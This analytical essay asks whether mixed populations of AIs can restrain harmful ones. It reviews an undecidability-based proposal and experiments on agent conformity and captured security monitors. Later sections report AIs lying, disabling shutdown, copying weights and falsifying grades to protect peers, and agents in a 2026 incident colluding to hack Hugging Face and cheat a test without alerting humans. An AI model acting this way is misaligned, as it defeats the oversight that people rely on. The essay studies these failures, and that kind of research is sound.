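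However, people have to survive until then. A caring AI can copy a plan to build more data centres, but not one to cover the world's farmland with them, and it can't usefully copy an indifferent AI's threats against cities. If protecting people from the start costs the caring AIs a fifth of their earnings, the lead shrinks as before, although they can reduce the loss by postponing everything that isn't urgent.

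Dai argued that an AI that respects its owner's wishes may also have to respect the owner's mistakes, and that the owner may not understand a superhuman strategy well enough to approve it, whereas an unaligned AI needs no approval. Christiano answered that the owner could leave the strategy to the AI and ask it to gain flexible influence that stays under the owner's control. This makes the plan more competitive, but people must then trust the AI with decisions they can't judge. Christiano also worried that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

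The strategy-stealing argument is an answer to Hendrycks only if people have already solved much of the alignment problem. If they can't make AIs that use all their ability on humanity's behalf, unaligned AIs will have a cognitive advantage that no one can copy.

### Passing values on to successors

The caring AIs also have to make sure each new generation still cares. One person who replied to Adk suggested that this would be harder for them than for their rivals. Human values are complicated, and an AI may hold them without being able to write them down. It might therefore have to improve itself slowly to avoid creating a successor with different values. An AI with a simple, explicit goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, could check its successors more easily and improve faster.

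Suppose each new generation doubles an AI's resources. Indifferent AIs need ten months to build a generation, and caring AIs need twelve because they spend two months checking its values. After five years, the indifferent AIs have built six generations and have 64 times their starting resources, while the caring AIs have built five and have 32 times theirs. If the caring AIs started with a resource lead of 99 to 1, their lead is now 49.5 to 1, which is just too small to protect the 50 cities.

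Another forum writer gives a probability of at least 30% that competition will go on shaping AIs' values indefinitely. On this view, the AIs with the greatest advantage are those that don't much mind what their successors value, since they can experiment freely with new designs. Similarly, some countries gained a great deal of influence by founding colonies that later broke away, and might have founded none if they had insisted on perfect loyalty. The need to check every successor would put caring AIs at a disadvantage, but it would also hold back an AI that wanted only paperclips. The writer guesses that a future run by whatever AIs emerged from this competition would be about a tenth as good as one in which humans stayed in control.

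The person who replied to Adk thought caring AIs would therefore be safer coordinating to contain dangerous rivals than trying to become as capable as possible. If everyone had to wait twelve months between generations, the lead would stay at 99 to 1. The caring AIs would have to enforce that rule against AIs that could gain by breaking it, and start while their lead was still large.

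## The King's College London proposal for a diverse ecosystem of AIs

Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, and three co-authors want developers to give AIs different values on purpose. Most people in this debate instead treat such differences as something that will arise anyway and that humanity may have to survive. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) presents the group's argument that nobody can guarantee a very general AI will stay aligned with people. The group concludes that people would be safer with many AIs that have different goals and keep each other from extremes.

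*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), proposes "agentic neurodivergence". Developers would give each AI a different objective, so that one might maximise good outcomes, another follow rules, another look for the truth and another explore whatever is new. No central system would direct them, because it would be one more AI with the same problem. Like Drexler, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues expect variety to make AIs better checks on one another, but they start from a mathematical proof.

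### The impossibility claim

The proof relies on two results from the 1930s. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms and rules rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, a question known as the halting problem.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues assume that a generally intelligent AI must be computationally universal, meaning that it could run any program if it had enough time and memory. The limits on universal systems don't apply to simpler ones. For example, one procedure can settle every statement in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. But the researchers think an AI confined to something so simple could not be generally intelligent.

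*Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* argues that a universal AI will meet statements it cannot prove, so it will have to rely on rules of thumb or outside information, and people will not be able to predict everything it does. It also argues that a second system supervising the first will have unprovable statements of its own, so adding supervisors never produces a complete guarantee.

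No general test can show whether an agent's behaviour will eventually settle. This follows from Turing's proof that no general test can show whether a program will stop. An agent could run any program in the background, switching between answers while the program runs and repeating one answer after it stops. The agent's answers would then settle exactly when the program stops, so a test that worked for every agent could also show whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

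The unattributed objections below come from a close reading of the paper and its supplement, not from published reviews. The first is that this proof is about whether an agent's behavior settles, not whether the agent cares. An agent could settle on always recommending poisoning the reservoir, while a caring agent might never settle because it keeps revising its advice as it learns. The proof is easy to repair by using an agent that behaves well while the background program runs and does harm once the program stops. The same reasoning then shows that no test can identify every agent that will eventually do harm.

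### Why a particular AI may still be safe

Even the repaired proof shows only that no test works for every possible agent. People may still be able to prove a great deal about a particular agent. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops, but a program that prints "hello" once does stop, and a programmer can make almost any program stop by giving it a time limit. Engineers also choose what to build, so they don't have to work out what an arbitrary program will do.

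*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) accepts that alignment is undecidable in general but proposes designs that are certain to halt. Alfonseca and colleagues had earlier used computability theory to argue that nobody can ensure that a superintelligent AI is safe. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said that this argument does not rule out practical work on the safety of future systems.

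The agents in Zenil's own experiments were certain to stop, because each could write at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) per comment and every debate ended within 45 minutes. That didn't make them safe, but it shows that a limit on a whole class of systems need not apply to each member.

The practical difficulty is more serious than the mathematical one, because nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network cares about people, whether or not such a proof is possible in principle. Zenil has good reason to tell Dolan (2026), in *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help*, that people should be cautious about promises of perfect control. But the halting problem doesn't establish his stronger claim that some misalignment is unavoidable in sufficiently general systems. Every AI people ever build could turn out to be aligned even if no general test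 could have confirmed it in advance.

The proof also gives no reason to prefer many AIs to one. A group of AIs on a network can be described as one larger program, so there is no general test for whether an ecosystem will stay balanced either. The supplement concludes that steering an AI is impossible for the same reason, although the plan depends on AIs steering one another. The proposal's answer seems to be that influence can offer "soft" control without a guarantee. But imperfect safeguards on a single AI also offer control without a guarantee, so the choice between one AI and many depends on which fails less often.

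Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also suggest that the same limits will let people find AI allies against a harmful AI, apparently because AIs cannot be perfectly aligned with one another. But the lack of a general test for collusion doesn't mean AIs won't collude.

The supplement separately argues that if the agents are independent and their goals are unrelated, the chance that all of them become harmful together falls exponentially as their number grows. If ten independent agents each have a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one does is 65%, so the others must be able to stop it. Unrelated goals also don't make the failures independent, because ten AIs with unrelated projects might all need the same town's water.

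### The ten debates

The researchers had two groups of models, which they call proprietary and open, debate ten ethical questions. The questions covered basic income, AI's responsibility for reducing inequality, genetic enhancement, world government, access to food and healthcare, factory farming, euthanasia, free speech and surveillance. Another asked how to stop the exploitation of nature and animals "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". They chose this wording because it might lead some agents to propose harming people.

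The shared instructions allowed the agents to take radical or conventional approaches. The researchers also gave agents roles, such as putting humans first, balancing ecology against the economy, or maximising efficiency. The paper describes the agents as ranging from fully aligned to unaligned, but these differences came from prompts. A model told to maximise efficiency still has whatever concern for people it acquired in training, so the groups may not have included any AI that was indifferent to people.

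The proprietary models included ChatGPT, Claude 3.5, Gemini, Grok, Llama and Mistral. Including Llama is odd, since Meta lets people download it and the supplement also lists a version among the open models. The results list eleven open models, including Qwen, Openchat, CodeLlama and WizardMath, but this does not match the supplement's list of thirteen, so it is unclear which versions took part.

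Each group also had provocateurs, called red agents. In the proprietary group, a human expert in AI ethics defended extreme positions and questioned the value of human life. In the open group, Mistral-OpenOrca argued aggressively against putting humans first, and TinyLlama proposed extreme measures such as having AIs govern people to protect nature. The researchers scheduled interventions 30%, 50% and 70% of the way through each debate.

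The agents took turns, and a debate ended after 50 comments, after 45 minutes, or once the comments became repetitive. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments, slightly more than the 1,000 that twenty debates of 50 comments would produce, perhaps because some interventions did not count towards the limit.

### How the researchers measured influence

The main measure was an opinion stability index, which combines three scores for each comment:

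stability = 0.4 × meaning + 0.3 × complexity + 0.3 × tone

The meaning score compares an agent's comment with the recent conversation. The complexity score falls when the structure of the agent's text changes from one comment to the next, and the tone score falls when the text becomes more positive or more negative. The researchers recorded a change of opinion when stability dropped below a threshold set separately for each question. They linked the change to a provocateur if the provocateur had recently made a similar comment, or if the agent's stability tended to shift after the provocateur's arguments changed.

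| Measure | Proprietary models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Provocateurs | One human | Two AIs |
| Largest number of distinct clusters of meaning | 5 | More than 12 |
| Opinion changes linked to provocateurs, for a given model and question | 1–2 in the few cases where they occurred | Up to 3–5 |
| Shift in meaning between consecutive comments (0 is none) | Mostly below 0.4 | Up to 1.0 |

Among the proprietary models, Llama was the easiest for the human to influence. Among the open ones, Openchat changed its opinion most often in response to the provocateurs, while Qwen and Dolphin-Phi agreed with the provocateurs most. The tone stayed largely positive in both groups. According to the supplement, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi changed their tone without fully adopting extreme opinions, and both groups generally continued to favour protecting humans.

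The authors conclude that the open group was more resilient because its members were less likely to converge on one harmful view. They consider the proprietary models safer at first but harder to correct if they go wrong. The earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), said proprietary models were more sensitive to human attempts to change their opinions. This is hard to reconcile with the published finding that the human rarely caused a major shift.

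### What could explain the difference

The groups differed in several ways besides openness. The open group had twice as many provocateurs, which, according to the supplement, probably explains some of its greater variability. It also seems to have had more models, which makes more clusters likely. Some of those models, such as CodeLlama and WizardMath, were built for programming or mathematics. TinyLlama has only 1.1 billion parameters, and a weak model may change its position because it has lost track of the argument. Both groups always debated with provocateurs, so the results don't show how varied the open models would have been without them.

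The agents' memory limit of ten comments may matter too. If all eleven open models took turns and the limit covered everyone's comments, the other ten agents' comments would push an agent's last comment out of its memory before its next turn. It might then contradict itself without anyone having persuaded it.

The stability index can also count a change of tone as a change of opinion. Suppose the median stability in a debate is 0.8 and the quartiles are 0.7 and 0.9. The threshold for a change of opinion is the median minus half the distance between the quartiles, which is 0.7. Now suppose an agent repeats its earlier view and scores 0.8 for meaning and 0.9 for complexity. If its tone stays the same, its stability is 0.89. If it sounds much angrier and its tone score drops to 0.3, its stability falls to 0.68, which counts as a change of opinion.

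Linking such a change to a provocateur is no more certain. The score for immediate influence gives equal weight to closeness in time and similarity of meaning. In a debate of 50 comments, a comment two places away from a provocateur's comment scores about 0.6 for closeness in time. If it scores 0.7 for similarity, the average is about 0.65, and anything above 0.6 counts as influence. Two agents that disagree about euthanasia could easily write comments that similar, because they are discussing the same subject. The formula also doesn't account for which comment came first, so it could attribute a change to a provocateur that commented only afterwards.

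The researchers checked a sample of the debates and used several measures to reduce the risk of relying on a single misleading one. They did not report a check by independent readers. ChatGPT, which took part in the debates, also classified how risky each comment was.

### Swaying an agent and stopping it

Even a perfect measure of AIs' opinions would miss much of what mixed deployment requires, including whether the AIs can restrain one another. Suppose an indifferent AI is draining a town's water to cool its computers. Other AIs might persuade it to write that everyone deserves clean water, and it might still keep pumping. To restrain it, they would have to close the valve, cut its power or make it expect a loss large enough to change its plans, all of which they could do without changing its opinion.

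Influence can be enough to restrain AIs that have to agree before acting. For example, if seven AIs vote on whether to divert the water and four are in favour, changing one of those four votes is enough to stop the diversion. The debates are most relevant to committees like this. But a committee, like the shared veto that one of Adk's respondents suggested, works only if none of its members can act alone.

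A change of opinion may not last either, because persuading a model during a conversation doesn't alter its learned parameters. A fresh copy starts with the old tendencies. And an AI pretending to care about people has good reason to say that the others have convinced it.

A related reservation, in a ScienceBlog article on the paper, is that the idea remains untested for AIs that run infrastructure or make medical decisions. Zenil accepts that the experiments were much simpler than the real problem. He told Dolan that the results were a proof of principle, not a finished plan for governing AI.

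### Influence in both directions

In the open group, the agents arguing for extreme positions had the most measured influence. The researchers count this as evidence of resilience because it kept the group from agreeing too quickly. But the strategy needs caring AIs to influence harmful ones, and in this group the extreme agents had more influence than the others. The researchers didn't test whether the other agents could correct one that was harmful from the start. Their claim that proprietary models would be harder to correct is therefore inferred from how well those models resisted provocation, and in the 2025 version they say only that this "could" be so.

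An agent that is easy to influence can be more or less likely to favour harming people than a stubborn one, depending on its initial position and the arguments it hears. Suppose a quarter of those arguments are for harming people and the rest are for protecting them. Each round, the agent hears one argument and adopts that argument's position with probability 0.5 if it is easy to influence or 0.02 if it is stubborn. The table shows the chance that the agent favours harming people after ten rounds.

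| Agent | Starts out caring | Starts out harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to influence | 25% | 25% |
| Stubborn | 5% | 86% |

Being easy to influence makes the harmful agent much safer but the caring one more dangerous. Across a population of agents, it helps only if more than a quarter start out harmful. Easily influenced agents end up reflecting the arguments around them, so they do better than stubborn ones only if they start out worse than those arguments. If developers succeed in making most AIs care about people, stubbornness is an advantage, and so is the proprietary models' resistance to provocation.

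Ideally, agents would be open to good arguments and resistant to bad ones, but present systems may respond to things that aren't arguments. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, found that AI agents are typically much more sensitive than people to how a choice is presented. Some cues improved the agents' decisions and others worsened them. Advanced reasoning models were less affected, but using them to reduce the effect was costly.

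Easily influenced AIs could also make human misuse easier, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues consider the main danger. They think AIs are unlikely to develop an intention to harm people by themselves, because AIs lack the evolutionary history behind human conflict. But an indifferent AI, like the coffee-fetching robot, can do harm without intending to. And if the main threat is people with bad intentions, variety among AIs is a limited defence because, as Dolan notes, it does not stop such people from exploiting the systems.

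The paper describes a simulated setting with resources, shared tasks and possible conflict, but its reported results are all about the agents' comments. A more direct test of the strategy would give one agent a harmful goal and control of a resource the others need. The others could first argue with it and then try to block it, and the researchers would record what happened to the resource as well as what the agents said.

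## What experiments with mixed groups of AI agents have found

In the experiments closest to such a test, researchers put a few committed agents, which keep their position whatever the others say, into a group of ordinary ones and watch which way the group moves. Less is at stake than a town's water, but the results show how far a minority can change what other AIs choose and whether the change lasts.

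### How a few agents can turn a group

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs were political, such as gun rights versus gun control, and a few were trivial, such as cats versus dogs. Each group had 50 agents running on the same model. At every step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it the opinions of the other 49 and asked it to choose which opinion to support. The agents had no memory, gave no reasons and could not see their own previous choice.

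One pair of opinions was about whether to classify people by gender self-identification or by biological sex. With Google's Gemma 3 27B model, groups that started evenly divided consistently settled on self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started out supporting biological sex, some groups still settled on self-identification and others on biological sex. When 45 did, virtually every group settled on biological sex. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, because the group adopts the opposite of the view it would have reached from an even start. The term doesn't imply that either view is better.

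Two tendencies explain these results. Agents follow the majority, and they also have a bias towards one of the opinions. Let m be the lead of opinion A, meaning its supporters minus those of opinion B, divided by the size of the group. The chance that an agent chooses A is then close to

P = ½(1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

where β measures conformity, h measures bias towards A, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the other atoms and with any outside magnetic field.

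Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, so agents slightly favour A. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time. If all the others support B, it chooses A only about 3% of the time. A group that starts evenly divided therefore drifts towards A, but one that starts united behind B stays there. In a group of 50, the tipping point is about 30 supporters of B.

Committed agents can push a group past its tipping point because the others count them as part of the majority. The table shows the results of the researchers' formula for a group of 50 agents that starts out supporting A, using illustrative values of β and h.

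| Conformity (β) | Bias towards A (h) | Committed agents it takes to turn the group to B | After they leave | Committed agents it takes to turn it back to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.02 | 4 | Stays with B | 3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 15 | Stays with B | 6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 37 | Returns to A | 0 |

Four agents are enough in the first row because both tendencies are weak. Only about 89% of the group supports A initially, so a small push starts a drift that conformity then strengthens. De Marzo and colleagues report that in some cases fewer than 10% committed agents can turn a group of 50 or more, but this isn't typical. In their main example of a lasting change, on the gender question, they added 35 committed agents to the 50 ordinary ones, although fewer might have been enough.

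A group can keep its new view after the committed agents leave, even if no one remembers them, because each ordinary member now sees that most of the others hold that view. But if the agents' bias toward their original view is strong enough, they go back to it. When researchers added 225 agents committed to non-renewable energy to a group of 50, the group returned to renewable energy after those agents left.

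The researchers estimated that groups could get stuck on the less favoured view for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with ChatGPT. They used small versions of the commercial models and kept reasoning off or minimal. These figures may overstate how easily more careful agents would conform, because an agent that sees only a list of opinions and has no chance to think about them has little basis for choosing except the majority view.

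The last column of the table is encouraging for mixed deployment. Committed agents can also restore the view that a group's members favour, and it takes fewer of them to do this than to turn the group against it. A few caring AIs that nobody can sway would therefore have an advantage if most other AIs already leaned towards protecting people, but the uncaring AIs would have that advantage if most leaned the other way.

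### Security monitors under pressure

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, used a task closer to real monitoring. Groups of 12 agents, all running on Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether to escalate a security alert for human review or dismiss it. The agents met in random pairs and remembered their last five encounters. The researchers built some pressure to conform into the prompt, which offered 100 points for matching a partner's choice and deducted 50 for differing. After 15 rounds, they replaced up to six agents with committed ones that always dismissed the alert.

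Testing the model alone poorly predicted how groups would behave. Two alerts about the same backup differed only in whether a minor log record was missing or had arrived late. Alone, the model dismissed the alert 39% of the time when the record was missing and 35% when it arrived late. In groups with no committed agents, the figures were about 26% and 54%.

Magistrali and Shani could still forecast the effect of an attack by watching a group beforehand. They recorded how often an agent dismissed an alert depending on how many of its last five partners had done so. They then calculated how often agents would see dismissals during an attack. With six committed agents in the group, an ordinary agent has eleven possible partners. If the other five ordinary agents dismiss the alert half the time, the agent sees dismissals in (6 + 2.5)/11, or 77%, of its encounters, compared with 50% before the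 attack. This makes it dismiss more often, so the others see more dismissals too. The forecast is the dismissal rate once this process settles.

The researchers predicted that ordinary agents would dismiss the alert 60%, 65% and 68% of the time with two, four and five committed agents, respectively. The measured rates were 61%, 66% and 68%. The test was not very demanding, because guessing 65% every time would also have met their target of coming within five percentage points. The method also came within five points for groups of 24 and 48, although it tended to predict slightly too many dismissals.

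Predicting when a group would be captured was harder. The researchers counted a group as captured when at least three-quarters of its ordinary agents dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row. In one test, where each group had six committed agents and agents could not see one another's reasons, all eight groups were captured within 60 rounds. But one of eight groups without any committed agents was also captured, apparently by chance. The researchers also looked for warning signs in the fluctuations before capture. Rising variance, the best-known candidate, gave an alarm before only one of 18 captures.

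A clear rule protected the groups much better than judgement did. In one version, the instructions forbade agents to dismiss an alert if a required audit record was missing. Even when six committed agents made up half the group, the ordinary agents broke this rule only 1.1% of the time, or 4.9% if the committed agents also argued for dismissal. No group reached capture. This supports Barak's preference for AIs that follow a written specification, at least where the specification clearly covers the case.

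### Sharing reasons and repairing the group

On the alert with the missing log record, three committed agents arguing a bad case had little effect when ordinary agents could read one another's reasons, but sharing reasons alone raised dismissals nearly as much as the attack did. With reasons hidden, the attack raised dismissals from 26% to 47%. With reasons visible, dismissals were 43% without the attack and 41% with it.

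The researchers then ran a more careful comparison on the alert whose log record had arrived. They continued each of six groups both with and without six committed agents. In one version, they replaced the ordinary agents' reasons with random words to check whether the content of those reasons mattered.

| What agents saw besides their partners' choices | Dismissals without attack | Dismissals with attack | Groups that reached capture |
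|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons from ordinary agents | 56% | 70% | 6 of 6 |
| Real reasons | 62% | 65% | 6 of 6 |
| Random words | 37% | 51% | 1 of 6 |

Sharing real reasons reduced the attack's effect from 14 percentage points to 3. But the groups that shared them started closer to capture and reached it after 17 rounds on average, compared with 20 for groups without reasons. Random words gave the best protection, apparently because they made agents less willing to dismiss the alert at all. Someone who measured only the attack's effect would have wrongly concluded that sharing real reasons was the best defence.

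Repair restored the average dismissal rate more consistently than it restored individual groups. After capture, the researchers replaced the committed agents with new ordinary ones, made them behave as ordinary agents, or removed them. Average dismissals fell to between 52% and 55% in each case, close to the level before the attack. All four groups that received new members returned to roughly their own starting rates, but only one of the four groups that lost their committed members without replacement did so, and all four of those groups later reached capture again. However, the researchers watched the removal groups for longer, and a repeat of the replacement test with eight groups was inconclusive, so replacement may not be better than removal.

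These recoveries are compatible with De Marzo's finding that groups can stay turned, because a group can get stuck only if a change in what agents see produces an even larger change in what they do. In De Marzo's formula, this requires β to be above 1. Magistrali and Shani estimated that a ten-point rise in dismissals would make ordinary agents dismiss at most about nine points more often, so the effect should fade after the committed agents leave. Their range of uncertainty extended just above ten points, so they couldn't rule out a group getting stuck.

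The choice of model may explain part of the difference. De Marzo's groups running on Llama 3.1 8B didn't get stuck on the gender question either, although those running on Gemma did. Magistrali and Shani also tried Qwen, Gemma and Phi models on their alerts, but these gave such one-sided answers that the method couldn't show how they responded to pressure. The Llama groups' recovery is therefore not enough reason to assume that a different group of monitors would recover.

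### Changes that are easier in one direction

The share of agents needed to change a group's behavior also depends on which behavior they promote. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents met in pairs and tried to choose the same word as their partner. After a group had agreed on a word, the researchers added agents committed to another one. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to change its word, depending on the model and the words.

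In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured what share of a group's agents must be committed to a new word before the group switches to it. They tested every pair among eight names for emotions, using four models and a mathematical description of large groups. For one pair, with a DeepSeek model, 3% committed agents could switch the group from one word to the other, but the reverse switch took more than 63%. Some switches happened without any committed agents, and others were impossible however many there were.

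They also found that a minority too small to move a group directly from one word to another may still succeed by moving it to a third word first. Fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate step required fewer committed agents in total than the direct change. But an attacker needs only one such route, and a developer who tests only the direct change would miss it.

For example, a group of monitors might resist pressure to ignore alerts about missing records but agree to let a colleague decide what to do about them, and later agree that the colleague can ignore them. The experiments by Flint and colleagues show that a group's resistance to a harmful proposal is poor evidence that it will resist the same proposal in stages. They do not show how often safety rules have this weakness, because they used words with no moral importance.

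### When well-behaved agents win

Ordinary agents do much better when they can check the answer for themselves, because they don't have to rely on what other agents tell them. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested networks of seven agents, some of them malicious, on school-level maths problems. Under most arrangements, the language-model agents reached a correct consensus even with six malicious members. More traditional software agents failed once two or three members were malicious.

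The way agents are organised also affects how well a group copes with faulty members. In the 2024 paper *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, researchers inserted mistakes into agents' work on four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% under two other arrangements. Letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector to correct their messages fixed up to 96.4% of the errors.

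*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) describes a system that learns which agents to trust by gradually lowering the credibility of those that behave badly. It worked even when more than half the agents were adversaries. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), increasing the number of well-behaved agents from four to eight generally reduced a single attacker's influence. Making those agents more persuasive also reduced it.

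These results support the hope that good AIs can outvote or correct bad ones, but mainly on questions whose answers someone can check. A monitor can't verify that a plan will be good for people in ten years as easily as it can verify a sum. Credibility scores help only if the system can recognise bad work. Correlated errors would also make inspectors less useful.

### A simulated world with models from several developers

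The agents in the tipping experiments differed mostly in their instructions, but those in Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* also differed in who had trained them. The company created five simulated worlds where agents had to obtain energy to survive. They could make laws together and commit crimes such as arson. Four worlds each ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of models. Each simulation was meant to last 15 days.

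Fortune (2026) and heise's *Research simulation* reported very different outcomes:

| World | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kept order, and all its agents survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 crimes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Collapsed after four days |
| GPT-5-mini | Two crimes, but lasted only seven days |
| Mixed | More than 350 crimes and only three survivors |

The mixed world differed enough from Claude's to suggest that a few peaceful agents can't reliably keep the rest in order. The agents in Claude's world approved 98% of proposals, while the mixed world had the most disagreement and substantive debate, according to Fortune. That debate didn't prevent the crimes or preserve most of the benefits of Claude's world, though supporters of diverse AIs might still welcome it.

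This is only weak evidence against mixed deployment. A world's crime total doesn't show which agents committed the crimes or whether any tried to stop them. Emergence AI ran each version several times and saw the same broad pattern, but the published figures come from one run. A low crime rate also doesn't mean the agents cared, since GPT-5-mini's world had almost no crime and still failed.

### Whether AIs expose or protect one another

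People who rely on AIs to monitor each other need them to report misconduct and, if necessary, help switch another AI off. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, suggests that AIs may do the opposite. The researchers tested eight models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In a scenario described in Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026), a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI.

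All eight models protected the other AI in some cases, although nobody had asked them to. They had learned only that it existed and how it had behaved towards them in the past. They gave false information, disabled shutdown mechanisms, pretended to comply, or tried to copy the other model's learned parameters to another server. In some conditions, they did this up to 99% of the time.

Some of the models were assigned to grade another AI's work. According to Fortune (2026), a model would sometimes grade accurately when it thought people were watching and falsify the scores when it thought they weren't. This is a direct problem for Karnofsky's idea of using AI auditors. Unlike the checker in Yudkowsky's example, these models protected their peers without being bribed.

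The models protected cooperative peers more strongly, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like "AI solidarity". If it is aversion to harm, caring AIs might also hesitate to switch off a dangerous AI, for much the same reason that they would hesitate to hurt a person. But an uncooperative AI isn't necessarily dangerous. The experiment would be more relevant if the models could easily report a peer that they knew had harmed people.

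The models also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present. Adding a second AI as a safeguard could therefore make the first one harder to control, even if the two never agreed to cooperate.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many AI agents had a chance to restrain or report one another during an incident that was not a planned experiment on group behaviour. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills. Each was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to communicate and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

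The investigators counted about 1,200 agents that communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the other 500 were active at other times or worked on other ways to cheat on the test, and most had not objected to the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active in the group during the attack quickly joined it. The investigators describe one agent that decided the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another avoided a step that could have disrupted Hugging Face's systems but continued with the rest of the attack.

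Mutual restraint had one small success. An agent wanted to email a real person to ask for access to private data, and first asked the other agents whether they objected. One objected that this would be manipulative, and the email was never sent. But the agent that objected appears to have had a leading part in the attack itself.

No agent alerted a human. The investigators' search found between three and six that briefly considered doing so, according to the newsletter Platformer. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One that recognised this reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the conformity in De Marzo's experiments, although these agents also had something to gain. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about how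 the test was scored and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group.

The incident did not test how agents with different values behave together. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. They had similar tasks and a common interest in fooling the scoring program. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. The agents that met were also an unusual sample, because many found each other while looking for ways to cheat. The 90% figure therefore can't show how the tens of thousands of other agents would have behaved.

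The investigation depended on one AI reporting honestly on others, because there was too much material for people to read. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. Using an analyst model from another developer would have removed one reason to doubt the analysis, but the peer-preservation results suggest that others might have remained.

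### Opinions without values or power

In most of the experiments, researchers assign the bad behaviour. A committed agent may repeat one answer, while a malicious agent may be told to mislead the group, like the provocateurs in the King's College London debates. Such an agent has no goal that it would pursue in other situations or hide until a better opportunity arrived, so it can't decide that a compromise would serve that goal better than continuing to argue. These experiments can therefore show how a group responds to pressure, but not whether an indifferent AI would accept an equal split of resources.

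Researchers could test the strategy more directly by training agents to have different dispositions instead of giving them different instructions. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that changing the alignment of related models could systematically change how much groups cooperated. Researchers could put such models together on tasks their training had not covered and check whether their differences lasted.

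The agents also had very little power over each other. An agent in De Marzo's experiments lost nothing when the majority disagreed with it, and the majority could not switch off a committed agent or take away its computers. Such experiments leave out the threat of retaliation that might restrain the coffee-fetching robot. Emergence AI's agents could harm each other, and the peer-preservation models could affect whether another AI kept running, but only inside simulations. The Hugging Face agents affected real systems, but none controlled the others the way police control a criminal.

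The tipping experiments also used ordinary agents of similar ability, usually copies of one model, so they cannot settle the dispute between LeCun and Yudkowsky about whether many ordinary AIs could contain an exceptional one. A highly capable agent might need fewer allies to win over a group, or might act without persuading anyone. Testing this would require groups with a dangerous agent that was more capable than its monitors and could gain real advantages inside the experiment by escaping their control.
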